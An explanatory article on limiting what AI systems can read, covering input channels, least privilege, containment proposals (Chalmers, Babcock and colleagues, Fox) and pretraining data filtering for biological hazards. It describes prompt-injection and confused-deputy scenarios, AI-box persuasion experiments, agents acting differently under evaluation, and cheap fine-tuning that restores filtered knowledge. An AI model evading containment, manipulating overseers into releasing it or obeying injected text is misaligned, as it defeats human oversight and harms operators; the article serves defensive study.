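# Restricting what an AI system can read: containment and its cost in usefulness

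## What it means to restrict what an AI system can read

An AI system's read access is the data it can take in, as distinct from the actions it can take. This data includes the large body of text its developer trains it on, the requests users type, and, in many current products, documents, web pages or emails that software fetches for it as it works. Operators can restrict read access by filtering the training data, disconnecting the system from the internet, or narrowing the set of files it can search. These restrictions are forms of containment, which means limiting the harm a system can do by limiting its connections to the world, whatever its intentions. They also take away data the system could have used, or slow down the people who work with it, so the practical question is usually whether the protection justifies the loss.

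Most of the systems discussed here run on large language models, programs that learn from text how to produce text. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account to carry out a task over many steps. It therefore takes in far more information, from more sources, than a plain chatbot that stops after answering.

### The input channels

An input channel is a route by which data reaches a model. Training data goes in before release and changes the model's internal parameters, so its effects stay with the model wherever it runs. Nearly everything else goes into the context window, the text the model processes while producing an answer. Retrieval, for example, fetches documents at the time of a request and adds them to that text. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five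 countries describe an agent as a language model joined to tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Most of those parts feed text back to the model.

| Channel | Who can open or close it | Who writes what comes through it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | Largely strangers, where the text comes from the public web |
| Standing instructions | The operator | The operator |
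| User's prompt | The operator | The user |
| Uploaded files | The operator, then the user who picks the file | Anyone who had a hand in the file |
| Retrieval from an organisation's documents | The operator | Staff, and outsiders who send them documents |
| Memory of earlier sessions | The operator, sometimes the user | The system, from whatever it took in before |
| Live web and incoming email | The operator | Anyone |
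| Tools and other agents | The operator | The supplier, or an attacker who has compromised the tool |
| Sensors | The operator | Physical surroundings, and anyone able to alter them |

The people named in the second and third columns are often different, which causes much of the difficulty. For example, a developer chooses which collections of web text to train on but does not write them. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide written with the FBI and other agencies, estimates what tampering costs. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, some of which are on expired domains. An attacker who buys those domains controls what later downloaders receive from them. Buying enough of a dataset to corrupt it effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and $60 in some. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes snapshots at known times. An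 attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot, leaving editors no time to revert the changes. Analysts estimate that an attacker could corrupt up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

An organisation that rents a model from a developer can restrict only what the model reads after training.

### Reading and acting

Computer scientists distinguished reading from acting long before language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read as opposed to permission to write. In the agencies' 2026 guidance, a calendar bot has too much read access if it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant has too much power to act if it can write to any inbox.

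Restricting what an agent can read does not remove its write access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. The agent only needed to read the request, so limiting which files or web pages it could read would not have helped.

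A system cut off from the web can still act on what it learned in training. The same agencies warn that agents may fall back on this internal knowledge even when they have tools and documents available, often with no sign of it in the output. An operator who cuts off search therefore gets a system whose knowledge is older and perhaps less accurate, but still extensive.

Reading and acting sometimes overlap. A web search also sends a message, and whoever runs the server can read whatever the request contains. Cutting an internet connection therefore removes some of the system's ability to read and some of its ability to act. If there are fewer incidents afterwards, it may be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

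Engineers can also let a system read data but prevent it from releasing that data. Saltzer and Schroeder use "confinement" for doing this with a borrowed program. In principle, this reduces capability less than restricting what the program reads, since the program still sees what it needs. But it works only if engineers close every route out, and an agent with a browser and an email account has many such routes.

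### Four reasons to restrict reading

Secrecy is the plainest reason to restrict what an AI system can read. A system cannot leak a document that never reached it, however clever the attacker is or however badly the model behaves. This protection holds only if the document is missing from every channel, including training data, which attackers can sometimes reconstruct in part by studying a model's outputs. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input, which amounts to assuming that the system may reveal anything it reads.

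Operators also want to keep hostile text away from the model. Prompt injection is text hidden in a document, page or message that an AI system reads and follows as an instruction. It works because instructions and data arrive in the same context window, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Web search results can also carry injections. Filters can look for malicious instructions, but blocking a source keeps any injection in it from reaching the model.

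Another reason to restrict what a model can read is that some knowledge is hazardous. A developer who does not want a model to explain how to make a weapon can remove the relevant material before training, which is called training-data filtering. The concern is what a user might get out of the model, so it may not matter whether the material is secret or available in any university library. Filtering protects little if the finished model can look up the same material, so the developer usually needs to close both a training channel and a retrieval channel.

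The last reason is to limit what a system knows about its operators and surroundings. If a model tries to deceive the people who run it, it can use what it has read about them, its tests and its monitors. The agencies state that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation and that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, but give no figures for either claim. One theoretical proposal goes much further than current practice and distinguishes heavy from light containment by how much the system may learn about the outside world. This reason depends more than the other three on predictions about future systems.

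Restriction can also make a system less safe. Models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods when they lack the relevant internal knowledge, and the agencies recommend retrieving relevant documents to remedy this. They therefore advise operators to supply what the task needs and withhold the rest. This is sensible, but it leaves open how operators can tell what the task needs.

### One's own system and an attacker's

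The restricted system discussed so far belongs to the operator, but attackers have AI systems too. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), they build models into their workflows to automate reconnaissance, develop attack tools and analyse material. A hospital or a court cannot set permissions on a criminal's model, so it can only move its records to a place the model cannot reach. It can do this with an air gap, which is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside, or by keeping the records on paper.

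A company that limits what its own assistant can read makes the assistant worse at some tasks, but its staff can still open the files themselves. If the company instead takes records off the network to keep attackers out, its staff also lose quick access to them.

An attacker can also act through the operator's system. In another of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of that access. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity, and the audit logs look legitimate. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy". Limits on the agent would protect the company even though the attacker is an outsider.

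### Least privilege

The standard rule for deciding how much access to give is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces unintended interactions between privileged programs, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. In their airline example, a reservation agent can make or cancel bookings for passengers whose names he supplies, but only the boarding agent can print the whole passenger list.

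Two of their other principles matter almost as much for AI systems. The first is to deny access by default and keep an allow-list of the only sources the system may read. A mistake in an allow-list tends to block something the system needs, so somebody notices and complains. If the list instead names forbidden sources, a mistake lets the system read something it should not, and normal use may never reveal it. The second principle is to check permissions on every access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a system that checks an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, and an attacker who later exploits the stale approval.

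Current guidance applies the rule to agents, data and staff. For agents, the agencies recommend limiting access to the exact resources, operations and periods a task needs, with credentials that expire when the job ends. They also suggest separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, so that no single agent both takes in untrusted material and acts on it. The NSA guide recommends that organisations sort data by sensitivity and set access controls to match. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* applies least privilege to the staff who handle an AI system's sensitive data, which does not by itself narrow what the model reads.

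Least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job requires, which is often not true of agents. The six agencies distinguish agents from earlier systems partly by their ability to accomplish underspecified objectives, and when a job isn't fully specified, nobody can say in advance which files it will need. OWASP, a security community, offers a partial answer in *General controls*, which is to use statistical analysis to find the data fields that play no role in a model's performance and remove them. This suits a model that scores loan applications from forty fixed fields, but it helps much less with an assistant that might need one old contract once a year.

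### Three costs and how to measure them

Capability cost is the fall in task success or answer quality that a restriction causes. Evaluators can measure it by running the same tasks with and without the restriction and calculating the difference in scores. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend roughly this kind of test, varying an agent's access to resources such as web search or code execution. They acknowledge that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. An agent that behaves differently when tested would distort the result further.

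Auditability is how well someone can later establish what a system or person read and did. An investigator could measure it by sampling past outputs and recording how many she can trace to their sources and how long each takes. Restriction can make auditing easier or harder. Fewer open channels mean fewer logs to search, and the agencies note that agents' logs are often huge and repetitive. But a retrieval system can record every document it fetches, while an answer from internal knowledge leaves no such record, so closing retrieval may make answers harder to check. Moving records to paper also removes the automatic access log, and someone would have to keep a register by hand to replace it.

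Operational efficiency covers the time, labour and money the work takes. The usual measures are minutes per case, the size of the backlog, and the hours staff spend approving requests or carrying files between disconnected systems. A restriction can leave answer quality untouched and still reduce efficiency if a person must approve each new file. The agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency gains until standards mature, but they do not specify how large a loss of efficiency an operator should accept.

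### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company runs an agent that handles incoming email. Testers give it 200 ordinary tasks and 100 emails that contain prompt injections. With every sender allowed, it completes 160 tasks (80%) and obeys 30 of the injections (30%). The company then limits the agent to email from an allow-list of known senders. The agent completes 144 tasks (72%) and obeys 6 injections (6%). Task success has fallen by 8 percentage points and attack success by 24.

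It is tempting to call that a three-to-one bargain, but ordinary tasks and attacks do not arrive in equal numbers. Let *n* be the number of ordinary tasks in a year and *a* the number of attacks, let *V* be the cost of one failed task and *H* the harm from one successful attack, and let *E* be any extra running cost. The restriction pays for itself when

0.24 × *a* × *H* > 0.08 × *n* × *V* + *E*.

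With 10,000 tasks and 50 attacks a year, the company loses 800 completed tasks and prevents 12 successful attacks. Ignoring *E*, a successful attack must do about 67 times the harm of a failed task for the allow-list to be worth having. With 500 attacks a year, the threshold drops to about 7. An attack on an agent that can approve payments could easily exceed either threshold, but an attack on one that only sorts newsletters might not.

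The test is also small. If the testers treat the two runs as separate samples, the margin of error on the 8-point fall in capability is itself about 8 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from about zero to about 16 points. The 24-point fall in attacks is more certain, with a margin of error of 10 points, but it holds only for the hundred emails in the test. An attacker who learns of the allow-list will try to send email from an address on it.

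## The proposal to seal an AI system off from information about the world

The most extreme restriction on what an AI system can read is an empty allow-list. The philosopher David Chalmers considered roughly this measure for AI systems more intelligent than the people who build them. He was worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design successively better ones until the result far exceeds human ability. He suggested building such systems inside a simulated world, so that people could check that they were benign before giving them access to the real one. He called the ideal version of this a leakproof singularity.

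*the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about the talk in which he introduced the idea, lists his four rules: to create AI in simulated worlds, to allow no "red pills", to allow no external input, and to go slow. A red pill, which takes people out of a simulation in the film *The Matrix*, here means any action inside the simulated world that would let a system out.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

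Chalmers first considered how an AI system could affect the outside world. A system with a physical body could compete with people for space and energy, or injure them. A system in a simulation can act freely there without acting directly on anything outside. But people have to observe the simulation to get anything from it, and whatever they see has already leaked out. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system that has no effect on us is of no use or interest to us.

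The observers can also release the system, presumably by connecting it to the internet or giving it a body, and many of the benefits would come from doing so. A system that can talk to them could offer to cure diseases and end poverty. If it understood human psychology well enough, it could work out which message would persuade them to release it. Even if conversation were forbidden, a system that had read human texts could use them to model its observers, then behave inside the simulation in whatever way would lead them to let it out.

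Limits on action therefore depend on limits on reading. Chalmers argued that designers must also stop information from leaking in. They should not talk to the system or tell it about people, and they should keep quirks out of the simulated world, since a quirk might reveal that the world was designed and hint at who designed it. Even then, the system might try to escape just because designers might exist.

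He thought a vastly superhuman system would almost certainly escape if that were its goal. He was more hopeful about earlier, weaker systems, which people could watch for a while before allowing limited communication and, later, physical access. The version he published in 2010 replaced "no external input" with "minimize input".

Simulating something like a whole physical world takes enormous computing power. Designers could use a simpler world and run the AI's own processing separately, but the system would then find it harder to examine and improve itself. Chalmers thought this might not be a bad thing, since it would slow the intelligence explosion.

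His argument is convincing for a system that nobody observes, but it doesn't clearly apply to one with some output and no input. Such a system might still prove theorems, which require no facts about the physical world. But someone outside would have to choose the theorems, and the system would learn a little about that person from the choice.

### Heavy, medium and light containment

Few laboratories would do their research under Chalmers's rules. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) started from this reluctance in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. They saw containment as a way to test such a system while its makers work on its goals, not as a permanent solution. They distinguished three levels of containment and described how each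 would affect the information a system receives.

| Level | Standard it must meet | Examples | What the system may learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Strong theoretical reason to believe that even a superintelligent system could not get around it | A few yes/no questions with securely shuffled answers; running the system in encrypted form; a data centre in a very inaccessible place | A simulated world that provably reveals nothing significant about the real one |
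| Medium | Costs of the same order of magnitude as ordinary research | Stopping the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs; live outside supervision, tested with drills; specialised hardware | A virtual environment or well-defined domain with few clues about the outside |
| Light | Simple and convenient | Firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines | Anything except sensitive material, perhaps with a content filter to catch mistakes |

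The standard for heavy containment concerns security, while the other two standards mostly concern what researchers will tolerate. Babcock and colleagues expected that, in a race between developers, anyone who used heavy containment would fall behind. They also worried that researchers who ran into the limitations of a secure but awkward container might break something important to get around them. Light containment mainly suits groups that don't yet have an AGI and only need to stop one from escaping before they notice what they have built. Even for this purpose the tools have weaknesses, since every major sandboxing and virtualisation product that Babcock and colleagues examined had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years.

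They did not measure any of these costs. "The same order of magnitude" is also a generous limit for medium containment, since restrictions that made research five times as expensive would arguably qualify.

Babcock and colleagues' list of sensitive information includes personal details about the researchers, books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship, books on cybersecurity, and manuals for the hardware and software the system runs on. A somewhat more capable system could also learn psychology from novels, or learn about its surroundings from physics. Security engineers usually distrust defences that rely on keeping the design secret. Babcock and colleagues replied that AGI is a special case because researchers control everything the system learns from.

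That is true of a program that learns only from Atari games, which they gave as an arguable example of medium containment, but much less true of a language model trained on the public web. Such a model has probably read about psychology, sales and computer security before anyone thinks about containing it, so it fails even the light standard.

It is also unclear how much a system could infer from the little it receives. Babcock and colleagues cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who has speculated that a superintelligent mind could work out much about the world from very little data. They contrasted this with the view of Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, that a mind acquires knowledge gradually, through a great deal of observation. If Yudkowsky is right, leaving out some books would achieve very little. Babcock and colleagues found no theoretical work strong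 enough to settle the question.

### Whether anyone can prove that a machine is contained

Heavy containment requires a guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) studies when such proofs are possible. It treats an AI system as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and divides all information into classified and unclassified. "Classified" here means anything people do not want other agents to access freely, because doing so would harm humanity. An introductory physics textbook is unclassified, since a useful machine needs some information about the real world.

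Fox calls a machine contained if it meets two conditions:

- Its output must never encode classified information or cause it to leak.
- Its internal working must not leak classified information either, for example through the pattern of steps it takes.

These conditions restrict the machine's output but do not list what input it may receive, so the definition is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's confinement than to Chalmers's ban on input.

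A property of programs is decidable if a single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that containment is undecidable. A simplified version of the argument assumes that containment depends only on output. For any program *P*, one can write a new program that runs *P* silently and then prints a secret. The new program leaks the secret only if *P* eventually stops. A perfect leak-checker could therefore be used to determine whether *P* stops, which no procedure can do for every program.

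Fox proved that a property is undecidable if it depends only on a program's input-output behaviour and some programs have it while others lack it. He also proved that some properties that depend on how a program works are undecidable. A program with a given property is "robust" (not Fox's term) if every program that computes the same function also has the property. Fox showed that the property is undecidable if at least one program that has it is robust and a finite, nonzero number of programs that have it are not.

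Fox argued that containment depends partly on how a program works. Suppose someone changes a contained program so that it first writes a secret into its memory, erases it, and then carries on as before. Its output is the same, but anyone watching the memory could read the secret. If this counts as a leak, the result about input-output behaviour does not apply. The other result doesn't seem to apply either, because one can alter any contained program in this way, which leaves no robust members. Fox presented his view as a suspicion supported by argument, and did not prove whether containment is decidable.

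He nonetheless expected containment to be undecidable. His evidence included five role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to talk a human "gatekeeper" into releasing him. Yudkowsky succeeded in three. These results support Chalmers's worry about persuasion, but they have little bearing on whether a checking procedure exists.

The answer may matter less to a laboratory than it first appears, because undecidability rules out a single procedure that works for every program, not a proof about a particular program. Fox himself describes a plainly contained machine that only repeats back unclassified input. For a useful system, the harder task may be distinguishing classified from unclassified information precisely enough to prove anything.

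### Training without models of people

A narrower proposal is to withhold only information about people. This would take away what a system most needs to manipulate its operators, but it conflicts with value learning, another approach to safety, in which an AI system learns what people want and acts on it. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that value learning requires information about human preferences, and that the same information helps a system manipulate people. They hoped that some subset of it might be enough for value learning without being enough for manipulation, but they doubted it.

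Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into AI that does without human models. They used the term for anything a system learns about what people want or approve of, or about how they think.

Their main reason is that people can check a system's work more reliably if the system doesn't know about people. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and the design looks good to reviewers. If the system knows about transport but not about people, the design probably looks good because it is good. If the system has also learned what reviewers approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good, which may be easier to produce. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. The student's marks go up, but they become a worse measure of what the student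 knows.

They conceded that leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers change the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose flaws the reviewers miss. They thought this pressure was weaker because it acts only between versions, not throughout training.

They also worried about programming errors. If a mistake reversed the sign of a system's objective, the result would probably be worse if the objective concerned human preferences than if it concerned solving abstract puzzles. A system that models people accurately also needs only a small change to start manipulating them.

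Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of this idea called "STEM AI", a system trained on science and engineering but not on information about people. Developers already remove some hazardous material from training data, but removing everything about people would exclude far more. Hubinger called STEM AI's narrowness a potentially major concern for its ability to compete with other systems. He wrote of a related proposal that how much narrowness matters depends on whether truly general AI is feasible and economically necessary.

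Kumar and Garrabrant also conceded that sealing a system off in this way could limit its usefulness. Many tasks are hard to specify without reference to what people want, and a written objective usually leaves out something that matters. Even if a system excelled at proving theorems or manufacturing with atomic precision, people would still have to work out how to use that ability to bring about a better future. They also acknowledged that modelling people might be the best way to do some tasks well.

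They themselves raised a further objection, that facts about people get in anyway. A transit network is for human passengers, so describing the task already describes people to some extent. Puzzles carry information about whoever designed them. Chalmers's problem with quirks also arises here, in a system that nobody is trying to seal completely.

They answered that the amount of information still matters. An AI system trained in a computer-generated virtual environment seems much less likely to develop detailed models of people than one trained on human text and video. That seems right for systems of moderate ability, but it is less reassuring for the kind of mind Yudkowsky described, which could infer a great deal from a few clues.

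Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, objected in a discussion with Garrabrant that people make a system safer partly by overseeing how it reasons, and that their feedback teaches the system about people. Withholding information about people could therefore mean giving up a valuable kind of supervision. Garrabrant replied that supervision might fail precisely when a system models people. Inspectors might learn to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people, but he saw no hope that they could tell whether it was modeling people to help them or to manipulate them.

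The two agreed that some scientific work needs very little information about people. Shah's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He still thought it unlikely that a system could be trained to reason well about science in general without learning from people, because finding general methods of reasoning from scratch seemed much harder than learning them from humans. Garrabrant was less sure that a system could learn so much from human reasoning, and he thought even a modest chance of success justified more research.

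## Removing hazardous material from training data

Training a model without any information about people may sacrifice too much usefulness, but developers can filter training data to remove a narrower subject, such as how to make a biological weapon. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and block some answers. People who download a model can remove such safeguards, and the developer cannot recall their copies. Developers can also train a model on unfiltered data, then teach it to refuse hazardous requests or try to erase what it has learned. But fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of text, easily reverses these changes. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps or fewer were consistently enough, where a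 step is one update of the model's parameters. They wanted to know whether a model that had never learned the material would withstand more fine-tuning.

### How a filter works

The developer first has to define the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, chose biological weapons. As a proxy for truly dangerous material, they used published biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to the dangerous kind. It came from WMDP, a public set of test questions that comes with 24,453 papers on the proxy subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

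The developer then scores every document in the training data. There may be hundreds of millions of them, so it helps to start with a test that takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from the proxy papers and kept 6,178 terms that were relatively specific to those papers. About 92% of documents passed because they contained too few of these terms. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to be hazardous.

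Next, the developer sets a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at a probability of about 1%, because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping hazardous ones. The developer usually replaces the removed text so that the filtered model trains on as much text as an unfiltered one. Finally, the developer trains both models from scratch and gives them the same hazardous and harmless questions.

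The scoring step can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, compared six ways to detect material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous material a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and has a maximum of 1. A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96 when given written rules, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

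The large model needed too much compute to run on the whole training set, so Chen and colleagues used it only to recheck what the small classifier had flagged. The combined filter slightly increased hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspected that their test documents, which language models had written, differed too much from real training documents. They went back to the small classifier alone.

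### Why rare hazards make filtering wasteful

As an invented example, suppose a training set contains 400 million documents, of which 400,000 (0.1%) are hazardous. A keyword filter flags 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The developer can drop all the flagged documents or send them to a classifier, which confirms 90% of the hazardous documents it receives and wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless ones.

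| | Keywords alone | Keywords, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 392,000 | 352,800 |
| Hazardous documents that remain | 8,000 | 47,200 |
| Harmless documents lost | 19,980,000 | 1,998,000 |

Filtering by keywords alone removes about 51 harmless documents for each hazardous one, because there are so many more harmless documents to remove by mistake. The classifier reduces this to about 6, but leaves almost six times as many hazardous documents in the training set.

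The real keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* also had a recall of about 98%. In tests, between 44% and 58% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. That share is much higher than in the example, but it is a poor guide to how the list performs on ordinary web pages, because more than a third of the test documents were proxy documents and many of the others were biology papers. When O'Brien and colleagues removed everything the list flagged, they lost 8.42% of the documents in the main training set.

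It is hard to say how many hazardous documents can safely remain in training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. It also raises the question of whether a model could work out dangerous facts from the harmless documents that a filter lets through.

### What filtered models lose

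O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The last 50 billion came from a higher-quality mixture with more science. They varied the filter between these two stages. For the proxy questions, they used one test in which the model sees all four answers together and another in which it rates each answer separately. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

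| Filter | Proxy questions, answers together | Proxy questions, answers separate | MMLU, a broad knowledge test | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

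Every filter cut proxy knowledge substantially. The differences among the filters on proxy questions are probably too small to mean much, since each test had only about a thousand questions. The general scores hardly fell, and nearly all of the apparent improvement in the last two rows comes from a single reading test. The most compute-intensive filter used 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

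Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter reduced a model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an error of 0.4 points on each figure. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's score above chance. By the same measure, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% to 50% on the first proxy test and at least 84% on the second. The Anthropic model showed no significant loss in harmless chemistry and biology, code, prose or general knowledge, though the mathematics results were noisy. The model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, so it is hard to predict from this result how a filter would affect a much more capable one.

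Dropping a whole document because a few sentences are hazardous also discards its harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. Models small enough for their budget would show no measurable dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. Their classifier marked the medical tokens in each document, and they replaced these with a blank that the model was not trained to predict.

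Removing individual tokens from the training data reduced a model's ability in biology less than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of ability in medicine. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other subjects.

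Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and found that removing medical tokens from the training data made a model better at recognising them. That model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model often refused ordinary questions as well. They suggested that a model can easily tell text it has trained on from text it has not. It may be much worse at telling apart two subjects it has never seen, so a developer could not easily permit one and forbid the other.

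Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. In one study, even a small increase in deliberately introduced labeling errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, but the model then does worse on everything. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that confines hazardous knowledge to a chosen set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. This method removed hazardous knowledge better than filtering did when some labels were wrong.

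Filtering seems to suit some hazards much better than others. O'Brien and colleagues noted that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models that had seen it. They suspected that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise judges filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It is therefore uncertain whether removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive its operators would make models less inclined to do so, another aim that Chen and colleagues raised. Filtering is also difficult in computer security, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

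By 2025, several leading developers had said that they filtered harmful content from training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a little more detail. Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, and left filters for individual harms to future work.

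### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models by fine-tuning them on the proxy papers. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those added safeguards but restored none of the proxy knowledge in the filtered models.

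Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, nevertheless estimated that an attack of this size would cost less than $100 in computing. They assumed that the attacker already had suitable text, which may be the expensive part. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that producing the WMDP papers and questions had cost over $200,000, and that truly hazardous text would probably be harder to assemble. If so, the protection comes mostly from the scarcity of such text rather than the price of computing.

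Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression to make the removed knowledge harder to recover. They removed medical documents from the training set, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of them for one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then had to be trained on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to reach the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. General ability hardly changed, though ability in biology fell somewhat more than with filtering alone.

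A twentyfold improvement is large, but 2.09 million tokens is perhaps 1.5 million words, only about 0.01% of what the model read in training. An attacker could collect that much medical text in an afternoon. The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Nobody yet knows whether it keeps growing in models hundreds of times larger.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of proxy papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well. They lacked the facts but could still read and reason, so a web search could supply the facts. O'Brien and colleagues added that such a model offers limited help to an attacker, who could run the same search and read the paper. This seems right for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining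 fifty papers.

Data filtering worked better when combined with circuit-breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text. Models with both protections resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. No combination of protections held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Teaching the model false facts about the subject did not help, and sometimes raised its scores on the proxy questions.

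### Viruses in biological models

Biological models are a harder case because much of the data their developers remove is public. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences roughly as language models learn from text. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained on 9 trillion DNA letters from all domains of life. NVIDIA lists one safety measure in its description of the model, which is that the training data excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi). The data still includes viruses that infect bacteria.

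It is hard to say how much leaving out the viruses reduced Evo 2's usefulness because, as Maiwald and colleagues pointed out, nobody knows how well it would have done with them included. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also left out many viral proteins. Their model became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly any worse with other proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins, then compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the predictions and measurements rank the mutations identically. In the largest model, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score on 31 viral experiments by 0.124 and left the score on 186 other experiments almost unchanged.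 The loss grew with model size, since the viral score rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 across the filtered models.

However, most of the average decline came from one family of viruses, the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any decline. The filter may therefore offer little protection against misuse involving other families.

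Fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins restored the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. The fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse with non-viral proteins.

Fine-tuning also weakened the effect of data filtering in Evo 2, a genome language model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned it on a small set of viruses related to an excluded type. Within 50 steps, and less than an hour on one H100, it could predict sequences of the excluded type about as well as harmless sequences it had seen in training. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect people. This improved its predictions of sequences from other human viruses not included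 in the fine-tuning data.

Evo 2 may have kept some of the ability even without the removed data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a simple statistical model could predict some properties of viruses from Evo 2's internal activity, without any fine-tuning of Evo 2. A likely explanation is that viruses share much of their biology with the organisms whose DNA Evo 2 was trained on. The Arc Institute's review of Evo 2's first year says that the model can learn from examples in its prompt, as language models do, so a user might be able to supply some of the missing data there.

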